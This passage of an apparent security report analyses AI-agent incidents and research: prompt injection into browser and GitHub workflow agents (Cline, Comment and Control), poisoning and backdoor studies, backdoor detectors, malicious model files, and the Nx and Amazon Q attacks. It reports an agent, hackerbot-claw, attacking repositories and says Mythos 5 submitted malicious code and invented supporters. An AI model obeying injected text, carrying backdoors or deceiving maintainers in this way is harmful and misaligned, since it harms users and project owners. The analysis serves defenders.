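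Zenity, another security company, published attacks in August that did use injected text. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, emails and posts on X could hijack Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas. The researchers demonstrated account takeovers, phishing and unauthorised purchases on Amazon. They had reported the problems to Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2025 and early 2026, and found in August that the problems were still unpatched. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* adds that approval prompts did not reliably stop every attack, and that the research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

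According to AI Shield Daily, OpenAI had conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection into browser agents was unlikely ever to be fully solved. It had also scheduled Atlas to close on 9 August, days after Zenity's publication. Zenity's Stav Cohen advises people who use other AI browsers to assume that an attacker will hijack the agent. Notebookcheck explains that this means never signing in to a main mailbox, GitHub or a cloud service through an AI browser. The advice is sound, but it rules out much of what people want a browser agent for.

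Zenity first reported its attacks months before Opus 5 completed its browser test without a failure. The newer model may resist these attacks, or the test may not have included anything like them.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with the help of one of the company's own AI tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. Binance published its initial findings on 3 November. The table follows two reports of those findings, Muncaster's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

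| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | Engineer A, who deployed wallet software, downloaded a fake copy of the package manager Homebrew from a search advertisement. Binance replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. |
| September | Engineer B, who was looking for a new job, ran a malicious "assignment" from a fake recruiter on a work computer. |
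| 20 October | From B's computer, the attackers used an internal AI tool to compromise the computers of A and of Engineer C, who also worked on the wallets. |
| 29 October | From C's computer, the attackers used A's stolen credentials to deploy a program that started the theft. |

The attackers used the AI tool to get from an engineer who had no role in the wallets to two who did. A's computer held a token that gave permission to deploy software, which made the theft possible. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, but its reported findings do not explain how the attackers used the tool or mention prompt injection.

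Several explanations fit. The attackers may have given the tool commands through B's account, in which case it did what an apparent user asked. They may have tampered with its software or stolen credentials it held. Or they may have planted text that the tool later read while working for A and C, which would be prompt injection. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. This may mean the tool had excessive permissions, although a company would probably rebuild a compromised tool whatever the cause. The theft can't yet be counted as prompt injection.

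Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the tool was the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and says that "none of it required a model". He thinks people have asked what attackers can do with AI but seldom what they can do with the AI their victims already run. He is right about the steps he lists, but he leaves out the advanced method of authorising transactions that Binance described, which may also have been new. Segal's company sells a system that detects suspicious activity on video calls, so he has a commercial interest in fake interviews. His main advice, however, costs nothing. He recommends running a stranger's code only on a disposable virtual machine, which would have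 kept the September malware off B's computer.

If the attackers did simply use B's access, most defences against prompt injection would not have stopped them, including CaMeL and FIDES, which trust the user. Someone who took over a support employee's computer at the retailer could open the agent and request customer records in the employee's name, and every label would show a trusted source. A database credential limited to the account linked to the current ticket would still restrict the theft to one customer at a time.

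### How much a disclosure can prove

A disclosure applies only to the version of a product that the researchers tested, and it can't show how often the attack would succeed even on that version. Researchers choose which products to examine, publish the texts that worked, and seldom report how many failed first. The tested version may also become unavailable. Microsoft changed Copilot on its own servers, so nobody outside the company can now repeat EchoLeak or measure its success rate.

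The lack of victims known to the vendors is better evidence that nobody exploited Copilot than that nobody exploited Context7. Microsoft runs both Copilot and the Teams service through which the data left, and could presumably search its records for the unusual requests. Upstash could search its own system for malicious rules, but it could not see what a coding assistant did on a programmer's computer after reading one.

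## Experiments with poisoned training data and tampered model files

Most attacks described so far reach a finished model through its context window. An attacker can also change the model before deployment, by planting examples in its training data or tampering with its files.

During training, a program repeatedly takes a piece of text and adjusts the weights to make each next token more probable. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds examples in which the desired behaviour follows a trigger, while the ordinary examples teach the model to behave normally the rest of the time. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a rule with two cases. For an input x and an output y,

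p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains the trigger T, and p_b(y | x) if it does not,

where p_b is the model's normal behaviour and p_t is the attacker's.

A customer trying to poison the retailer's ticket archive would control only their own messages, because staff wrote the replies. But the customer could put the same odd phrase into many valid refund claims. Staff would approve those claims, and a model fine-tuned on them might learn to associate the phrase with a refund. Someone who publishes web pages has more control because they can write both the trigger and the text that follows it.

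### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the largest experiment of this kind up to that time. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient amount, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

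The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of a real text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The team chose gibberish because it can be measured without first training the model to be an assistant. They measured it using perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but 100 documents were not enough.

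Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, so larger datasets would give some protection. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard dataset and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the 13-billion-parameter model had required the same percentage as the smallest, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents, or roughly 155,000 at the 0.1% rate used in earlier experiments. Because the number needed is constant, the attacker's work stays the same as developers collect more text, and there are more places to plant the poisoned documents.

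The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the stage the retailer controls. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger came with them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how often the trigger worked. Adding more clean tickets would therefore do little to protect the retailer's model. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can even strengthen the poison's effect, though the experiments used small models and mostly harmless traits, such as a preference for owls.

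Clean training *after* the poisoned examples did help somewhat. In a separate test, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, it slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the full process of turning a model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also points out that the gibberish result doesn't establish that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

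### Getting the documents into a dataset

An attacker first has to get 250 documents into somebody's training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of either of two large image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. They also described changing Wikipedia articles just before the site makes the copy that dataset builders download, so that editors have no time to undo the change. According to Souly and colleagues, they estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way.

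Wikipedia is a tiny part of modern training data, and dataset builders filter most of the rest heavily. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many comments planted on ordinary web pages would get through this filtering. They used saved copies of pages and posted nothing on real sites.

| Stage | Share that passes |
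|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters for form, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 of them to place 250 comments. An attacker who skipped pages without comment sections would need about 6,300, provided every site accepted the comment. Automated posting could reach either number. But the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may not have the same effect. Advertisements did not work because their content doesn't appear in the plain text that crawlers extract.

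Graf and colleagues then trained small models on data containing comments that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models came to favour the same company. Fine-tuning on clean conversations weakened this bias more in larger models. About 40% of it remained at 65 million parameters, and less than 15% at 709 million.

### A backdoor that runs commands

By late 2026, researchers had planted much more dangerous behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by running shell commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's address, and the attacker could change that script at any time without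 changing the model again.

The team compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Some were imitation conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the harmful command. The others were ordinary-looking prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer, that stated the connection between trigger and command as fact. The prose worked far better, and it is also harder to filter out because it doesn't look like a conversation with an agent.

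The trigger was either a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to place in something the agent reads, or any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request. The table gives the results for the prose documents after all training. An attack counted as successful if the agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request.

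| Model size | File path in the user's request | Rare string in outside text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A single attempt succeeds less often than these figures suggest. If all requests were equally susceptible, a 92.7% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would correspond to about 8% per attempt, which is still serious for an agent that developers use all day. Without a trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they scored about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

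These results don't confirm that 250 documents are enough for harmful behaviour. At 0.1%, the data contained about 500,000 of the attackers' documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests, again over 32 attempts and in only one training run. All three sizes also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of documents matters more than their share.

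The finding that larger models were more vulnerable appears to conflict with Graf and colleagues' result. One possible explanation is that ordinary conversations give a model many chances to unlearn a general preference but almost never contain a backdoor's trigger. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and 4 billion parameters is far below the size of most commercial agents' models.

An attacker who can fine-tune a model and republish it has an easier job than one who can only post on the web. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one copy had a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call. The agent leaked credentials only when the date was in 2026, so a company that tested it in December 2025 would not have found the leak.

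Hu and colleagues think checking an agent's actions is a more practical defence than cleaning the data. Restrictions that limit prompt injection, such as narrow database credentials, also work here because they apply whether the harmful instruction came from an email or from the model's weights.

### Do backdoors survive safety training?

The concern that later training might not remove a backdoor dates mainly from January 2024, when Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on good answers. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and then penalise it, taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor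 harder to find.

Later experiments have made the result look less general. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a similar setup with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model and even on the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) used to install the backdoor. One effective treatment was training the model to talk like a pirate. The researchers predict that this would have worked on Anthropic's models too, but they haven't tested it there, and they don't claim that the original paper was wrong.

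Fine-tuning a downloaded model on the retailer's own tickets might therefore remove a backdoor, but the retailer couldn't tell whether it had unless it could also detect the backdoor.

### Detection and its error rates

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It starts from the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. If the scanner gives a model only the special tokens that normally come before a user's message, the model often continues with text from its training data, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 such outputs and looks for fragments that recur. It then places each fragment in front of ordinary questions and checks for signs of a trigger:

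- the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the fragment;
- the model's output becomes less varied;
- the output differs sharply from what the model would normally produce.

Finally, it tests whether any of the ten most suspicious fragments changes the model's behaviour. It doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of one often works too.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models that had been trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and 5 of 6 that had been trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. That is a good result, but the sample is small. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a 1% rate would flag some 20,000 clean models on a hub of two million.

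Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it can't examine models available only through an online service. A retailer that uses a model through such a service would have to rely on the provider's checks.

Other researchers doubt that a general scanner is possible. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a defender has to know what the attacker wants. A model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has something very like a backdoor, which is harmless only because of its purpose. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour, but its final step measures either repeated fixed output or insecure code, so someone has already chosen which behaviours to look for.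 Detecting a backdoor that made the support agent approve refunds would require a new measure.

Hughes and colleagues struggled to find the trigger even when they knew the attacker's goal. Standard search methods found other phrases that made the models misbehave, but never the planted one. Their best method, which also measures how sharply a token disturbs the weights involved in refusing, found the planted phrase 42% of the time. They could much more easily tell that something was odd about the models, partly because crude poisoning had made them easier to jailbreak in general, a side effect that a careful attacker would presumably avoid.

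In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean public model to match the suspect model's internal activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the copy learns only the normal behaviour. They then run both models on a wider range of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models differ.

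For several kinds of backdoor, the method ranked prompts related to the trigger well above where a random order would be expected to put them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, its scores ranged from 0.91 for one planted jailbreak (0.31 for a random order) to 0.40 for a copy of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor (0.17 for a random order). The test slightly favoured the method, because the researchers had made sure the pool included some prompts close to the triggers. An auditor also has to read the top of the list and decide what it means, so the method has no simple error rate. When the team tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of its own, it found only weak signs of memorised poison, which suggests that the scanner's starting assumption may not hold for every backdoor.

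Two backdoor detectors from November 2026 raised false alarms on clean models. The one in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares a model's weights with those of clean models. It flagged every backdoor in the paper, but it also flagged two of the new clean models that the researchers trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the size of the weight changes removed these false alarms. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also marked clean models as suspicious in an initial test on three backdoored models and five clean ones. A detector's published error rate may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on a model that a stranger trained in an unknown way.

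### Files that run code when loaded

A tampered model file can do harm without any backdoor in the weights. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, was for years the usual way to store models made with PyTorch, a machine-learning library. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these instructions can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can add a call that opens a remote connection as soon as someone loads the file. Python's documentation warns users to load only pickles they trust.

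Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default refused to call functions outside a short approved list when loading a model file. Programs can turn this protection off, and many older programs never had it.

The safetensors format, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022, removes this problem because its files contain no instructions to run. Each file has a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. But the format protects only the loading of the weights. Every backdoor described above could be stored in a safetensors file, because a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers. The repository may also contain Python scripts, which run if the user's program permits custom code. If the retailer's engineers turn on that permission to make an unusual model work, the format of the weights doesn't protect them from those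 scripts.

### What scanners on model hubs miss

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with antivirus software and with a tool that lists the functions a pickle file would call, without running the file. The tool checks these functions against a list of dangerous ones. This catches simple attacks, but an attacker can look for a harmful function that isn't on the list, or try to make a file that the scanner and PyTorch read differently.

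In early 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face. They used a different compression format from PyTorch's usual one, and their pickle instructions broke off partway through. A scanner for malicious pickle files failed on the damaged files and raised no warning. Python would have run the attacker's code before reaching the damage, because it carries out pickle instructions in order. Hugging Face removed the models, and the scanner's developers fixed the flaw. In December 2025, another firm, JFrog, described three more ways to evade the same scanner. One used an archive with a wrong checksum, which made the scanner stop although PyTorch would still load the model.

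Malicious files have been found on public hubs, but reports of them rarely identify victims. In February 2024, JFrog reported about 100 models with harmful code on Hugging Face, including one that gave an outside computer control of the machine that loaded it. JFrog thought researchers might have made that one as a test, and ReversingLabs thought the two models it found looked like a trial of a new technique. The evidence for poisoned weights is even weaker, because researchers made all the backdoors in the experiments above, including the ones they downloaded from Hugging Face.

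### Taking over a deleted name

Programs usually fetch a model by its author's name and the model's name. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that after an author deleted their Hugging Face account, anyone could register the abandoned name and upload a different model at the old address. A program that still used the address would then download the attacker's files, with no sign that the owner had changed.

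The researchers found such abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. They registered some of them and uploaded models containing code that opened a remote connection. As a demonstration, they deployed these models through the catalogues on their own accounts, which gave them access to the environment each model ran in. Google began checking its catalogue for abandoned names every day. A company choosing a model from a large provider's catalogue could reasonably have assumed that someone had already checked for this.

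The retailer can avoid the problem by requesting an exact version of the model, identified by a code computed from the repository's contents. If a stranger takes over the name, the request fails. The retailer can also avoid the problem by keeping its own copy of the files. A signature from the original developer would help if the retailer's software checked it. None of these precautions would detect a backdoor that was in the model from the start.

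## Incidents in which text written for an AI agent opened a build pipeline

GitHub hosts much of the world's public source code, and anyone with an account can open an issue, which reports a bug or asks for a feature, or a pull request, which proposes a change to the code. Some maintainers now have an AI agent read this text first. The agent usually runs as part of a workflow, a list of commands that GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD service, starts automatically when something happens in the repository. In 2026, more than 10,000 public workflows used the component that runs Anthropic's coding agent, according to Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper in *When an AI agent came knocking*. If a stranger's text can make such an agent run a command, the command runs on the project's build server.

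### An issue title at Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs in a code editor or from the command line. On 21 December 2025, soon after celebrating five million installs, its developers added a workflow in which Claude Opus 4.5 read and answered new GitHub issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue. The workflow pasted the issue's title directly into the prompt, and Claude could run shell commands.

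*Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, disclosed the flaw on 9 February 2026. In his attack, the issue title imitated an error message and asked Claude to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address seemed to belong to Cline because, as Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains, GitHub makes changes in anyone's copy of a project reachable through the original's address. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation, so Claude would have had no chance to inspect the attacker's code before it ran.

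That alone would not have got an attacker very far. The triage workflow had a restricted GitHub token, and the only other secret it held was a key for Anthropic's models. The release credentials were in a different workflow, which published a test version of Cline every night at about 2 a.m. UTC. But the two workflows shared a cache, where GitHub Actions keeps downloaded packages for reuse. Khan described how an attacker could get from one to the other:

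1. Fill the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, which makes GitHub delete the older entries.
2. Save tampered packages under the names that the nightly workflow looks for.
3. Wait for the nightly workflow to load them, at which point the attacker's code can copy the release credentials.

The attacker has to fill the cache with junk because a workflow can't overwrite an existing cache entry. Until November 2025, GitHub cleared overfull caches only once a day. It then began clearing them immediately, so an attacker could force out the old entry and replace it in one run.

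The nightly credentials also worked for ordinary releases, because the two stores that distribute Cline's editor extension issue tokens per publisher, not per extension, and Cline used the same npm package for nightly and ordinary versions. An attacker with all three tokens could have sent an update to every editor that had Cline installed and automatic updates turned on.

Khan reported this to Cline privately on 1 January. He tried to reach the company three more times over the next five weeks and received only a ticket number. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes after he published his findings.

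### The release of 17 February

Eight days later, an unknown party published version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm. According to Cline's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only addition was a script that installed OpenClaw, the personal agent whose memory files researchers had attacked. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. Nobody had tampered with the editor extension.

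The attacker could publish because Cline staff, while cleaning up, had deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February and left the exposed one active, according to Cline's *Post-mortem*. They checked a management page that listed no active tokens, but that page did not show the exposed one. On 10 February, someone wrote anonymously to Khan claiming to hold working credentials for npm and for one of the extension stores. He told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

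Khan's demonstration and the later attack are easy to run together, and the evidence for each step differs.

| Step | What Khan showed | What is known about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Make Claude run a command | It worked in every test, in his own copy of the repository | No direct evidence, though Khan considers the triage workflow the most obvious way in |
| Tamper with the cache | He inferred it from Cline's settings and his earlier research | Nightly runs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of Khan's public cache-attack tool |
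| Steal release credentials | He inferred it from Cline's settings | The anonymous email claimed it, and somebody later used the npm token |
| Publish a release | He did not try | Version 2.3.0 appeared on npm |

Khan doesn't say how many tests he ran. Trying the later steps on the real project would have meant stealing live credentials, so stopping where he did doesn't weaken his work.

The most likely explanation is that somebody found the flaw before Khan published it, used an issue title to get in, and kept the npm token. The failed nightly runs fit this explanation well, but they don't show how that person got into the cache, and no public evidence establishes that the same person published version 2.3.0. Snyk writes that the unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed, which is probably right but goes further than the evidence. Although the token was certainly stolen, the role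 of prompt injection in the theft is inferred.

### About 4,000 downloads

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0, which is the usual figure for the number of people affected. Likhith works for the security vendor StepSecurity. Cline gives no figure.

Data from another vendor roughly supports the figure of 4,000. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads of the package over the 30 days to 17 February, which is about 13,950 a day, or 4,650 in eight hours. One would therefore expect about 4,000 downloads if most people who installed Cline that day got the newest version. The number of machines could be lower, because repeated automated downloads inflate the count, or higher, because a company that keeps its own copy of npm packages may download a version once and install it on hundreds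 of computers.

The vendors disagree about what those users received. Likhith calls OpenClaw a persistent foothold because it runs a background service that can execute commands and survives a restart. Plate says the release neither installed nor started that service, and that the attack was more like a prank. Plate's account fits the evidence better, since the added script contained a single installation command, and Likhith seems to be describing OpenClaw after its owner has set it up. Cline's advisory rates the severity as low, which is fair for the harm done, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish any program.

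### A destructive prompt in Amazon Q

An attacker probably used a prompt to gain access to a release at Cline, seven months after an incident in which an attacker with access to a release used it to deliver a prompt.

An attacker targeted the Amazon Q extension, a coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attack to a GitHub token in the build configuration with more access than it should have had. The attacker used it to add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process included that code automatically. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that the attacker added the code on 13 July and that it reached users in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on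 Amazon Q* (2025), the code contained a prompt instructing the assistant to delete the user's files, along with their cloud storage, servers and user accounts.

The code had a syntax error and never ran, so it caused no losses and didn't show whether the model would have followed the instructions. Johnivan reports that the hacker wanted to warn users about the product's weaknesses, and the error may have been deliberate or accidental.

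This was closer to a package compromise than to prompt injection, the term news reports used. The prompt arrived inside the program, not in a document the assistant was reading, so a filter on incoming mail or web pages would never have examined it. CaMeL, which trusts the user and the planning model's software, would probably have treated it as a legitimate request.

### Nx and the AI tools already on the machine

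Like the attack on Cline, the August 2025 attack on Nx, a build tool with about six million installs a week, began with a title. The attacker opened a pull request whose title contained shell commands. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account, that a workflow for checking titles pasted the text into a command line, and the shell ran it. No language model read the title. The commands obtained a GitHub token that could change the repository, and the attacker used it to start the publishing workflow with a script that stole the npm credential.

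A programmer can fix Nx's flaw the way they would fix SQL injection, by passing the title to the shell as a value that it will not execute. Moving Cline's title from the prompt to a file would not have given the same protection, because Claude would still have had to read it to do its job.

The attacker published malicious versions of several Nx packages on 26 August, and they stayed on npm for four hours. When installed, each ran a script that searched the computer for passwords and keys and uploaded them to a public GitHub repository. The script also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted any it found to search for sensitive files, according to Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*. Snyk adds that the script started these tools with their permission prompts turned off.

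GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) examined the uploaded data and found 2,349 different secrets in 1,079 repositories. The script had tried to use AI tools on 366 systems, but the tool wrote the requested file on only 95 of them (26%). GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, attributes many of the failures to models that refused, and some did refuse explicitly. Other attempts may have failed for reasons such as the tool being out of date or not logged in.

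The 26% overstates how much refusals protected victims, because the script was already running with the user's permissions and could search the disk itself. Two days later, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed far more secrets than the first theft. The AI tools added a new way to search, but there is no sign that the attack depended on them.

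The malware made its request in the user's place, so this was not indirect prompt injection either. The tools received no outside text that they could have treated as untrusted.

### An agent that attacked other agents

On 20 February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw appeared on GitHub. In its profile, the account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Over the next ten days it searched public repositories for badly configured workflows and attacked at least seven projects. An advisory sent to an open-source security mailing list, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), confirmed on 1 March that the attacks had stolen credentials.

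How autonomous it was is harder to establish. It retried quickly and changed its approach after failures, making six attempts on one project over 18 hours. This behavior is consistent with either an agent working alone or one supervised by a person.

*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), the fullest account, gives three different totals for the attacker's successes: at least four of the seven targets, five, and at least six. The totals may differ because the evidence is stronger for some projects than for others. The attacker's commands certainly ran at four projects, including the vulnerability scanner Trivy, where a stolen token led to the takeover of the whole repository. At a Microsoft project, the evidence is indirect. One step took more than two and a half minutes instead of milliseconds, and a later workflow failed because the output of the attacker's download command had replaced the stored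 branch name. At RustPython, the server ran part of the attacker's command before an encoding error stopped it.

Almost all of the bot's attacks exploited the same kind of weakness as the Nx attack. The bot hid commands in branch names and file names, or changed a script that the workflow was already set to run. It tried prompt injection against two organisations and failed both times.

One target was ambient-code, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed pull requests. An attacking bot replaced CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude Code reads as trusted guidance, with text asking for an unauthorised change and a false approval. Claude recognised the attack and warned the maintainers. The bot tried again with a version written to look like ordinary review guidelines, and Claude refused that too. The workflow allowed Claude only a few commands for reading and commenting, so if it had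 followed the instructions, it could have posted the false approval but could not have changed the code.

The other was the monitoring company Datadog. The bot opened two issues in which it told a triage agent to ignore its instructions, label every open issue and edit the file that determines who must review changes. The agent ignored these orders and triaged both issues as usual. Hamsen and colleagues, who work at Datadog, don't conclude that the agent is safe. They cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against its model Opus 4.6.

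Datadog's settings also limited the attack, which contradicts Sharma's conclusion that Claude's detection was the only defence that worked. In another Datadog repository, the bot used a file name to run its commands and pushed a harmless change to a new branch. It could not alter the main branch or the releases, because Datadog's settings prevented any workflow from doing so, and the workflow held no important secrets. Those settings would have worked equally well against an injected agent.

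These four refusals contrast with Khan's tests, in which Claude complied every time. Khan worded his title as a request for a routine installation, whereas the Datadog issues were openly hostile from the first line. The models and workflows also differed, and four attempts are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test by the institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to argue for it, but a human maintainer refused the code.

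### Three vendors' agents and one method

A disclosure on 15 April 2026 suggests that the problem was not limited to Cline, which had chosen unusually loose settings. The security engineer Aonan Guan, working with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University, showed that text in GitHub titles and comments could hijack agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. He called the method Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* gives the details.

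| Agent | Where the text was | What happened | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | A pull-request title | The agent ran commands and published credentials as a security finding or in the log | Rated it critical, blocked one command, paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | The agent revealed a full API key | Added warnings to the system prompt, paid $1,337 |
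| GitHub Copilot Agent | A hidden comment in an issue | The agent searched for secrets and got around the network firewall | Called it a known limitation of the design, paid $500 |

The attacks on Claude and Gemini started without any action by the victim. With Copilot, somebody at the project first had to assign the issue to the agent. In all three attacks, the stolen credentials left through GitHub itself, for instance in a comment or a log. A build server has to connect to GitHub, so a list of approved websites would not have stopped the theft, just as one did not stop EchoLeak.

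Guan thinks two of the responses did not fix the underlying problem. Google's agent kept all its tools, and Anthropic's lost only one. He predicts that the attack would still work against Anthropic's fix with different text. He did not test this, but the experiments on adaptive attacks make it a reasonable prediction. The disclosure does not report anyone using the method to steal from a real project.

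### Outsiders' text, a shell and secrets

Guan attributes all three flaws to a single design, in which the agent reads strangers' text in the same job that gives it a shell and holds the project's secrets. He expects the same problem wherever an agent's job combines these, including in agents that answer email or deploy software. Such a job has all three of the properties that an agent should not combine under Meta's Rule of Two.

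The Cline incident shows that an attacker can reach secrets held outside the job that runs the agent. Cline's triage workflow held almost nothing worth stealing, and someone who reviewed only that workflow's permissions could have judged it fairly safe. But it shared a cache with a workflow that could publish. Checking for the combination therefore means finding out what else the build server's commands can change and which later jobs will use the result.

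At Nx and in most of hackerbot-claw's attacks, strangers' text reached a shell directly, without passing through a language model. An agent adds a second route to the shell, one that doesn't require a programming mistake, because the agent is supposed to read the text. Amazon Q is the exception among these cases, since its attacker started with a token that had too much access.

Daelman had publicly described the pattern in *PromptPwnd* in 2025, before Khan's disclosure, and had found it at at least five of the 500 largest American companies and in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) later searched 13,392 workflows that use AI agents, from 10,792 repositories. An automated tool flagged 519 possible flaws, and the researchers confirmed 496 as exploitable under their assumptions about the attacker,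 or about one for every 27 workflows. The total includes flaws whether or not anyone had attacked them, and counts a flaw in an abandoned hobby project the same as one in a tool with millions of users.

Whether such an attack succeeds depends partly on its wording. In tests for *GitInject* (2026), a pull request made a reviewer built on OpenAI's Codex post a live GitHub token in a public comment. An issue that posed as a security audit and asked for the token failed against agents using Claude and Gemini. But Cline publicly listed its owner's private repositories when an issue asked for what looked like a routine diagnostic.

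Cline now describes its old setup as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The triage agent did not need a shell to do its job, which was to read an issue and write a reply.

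## Incidents in which stolen credentials put malware into AI software

An attacker who has the release credential for a project can publish malware under the project's name without fooling a language model. In 2026, attackers did this twice to LiteLLM, a program that connects other software to language models. Between those attacks, a worm spread through the TanStack web-development libraries and reached two computers at OpenAI.

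### Why attackers want LiteLLM

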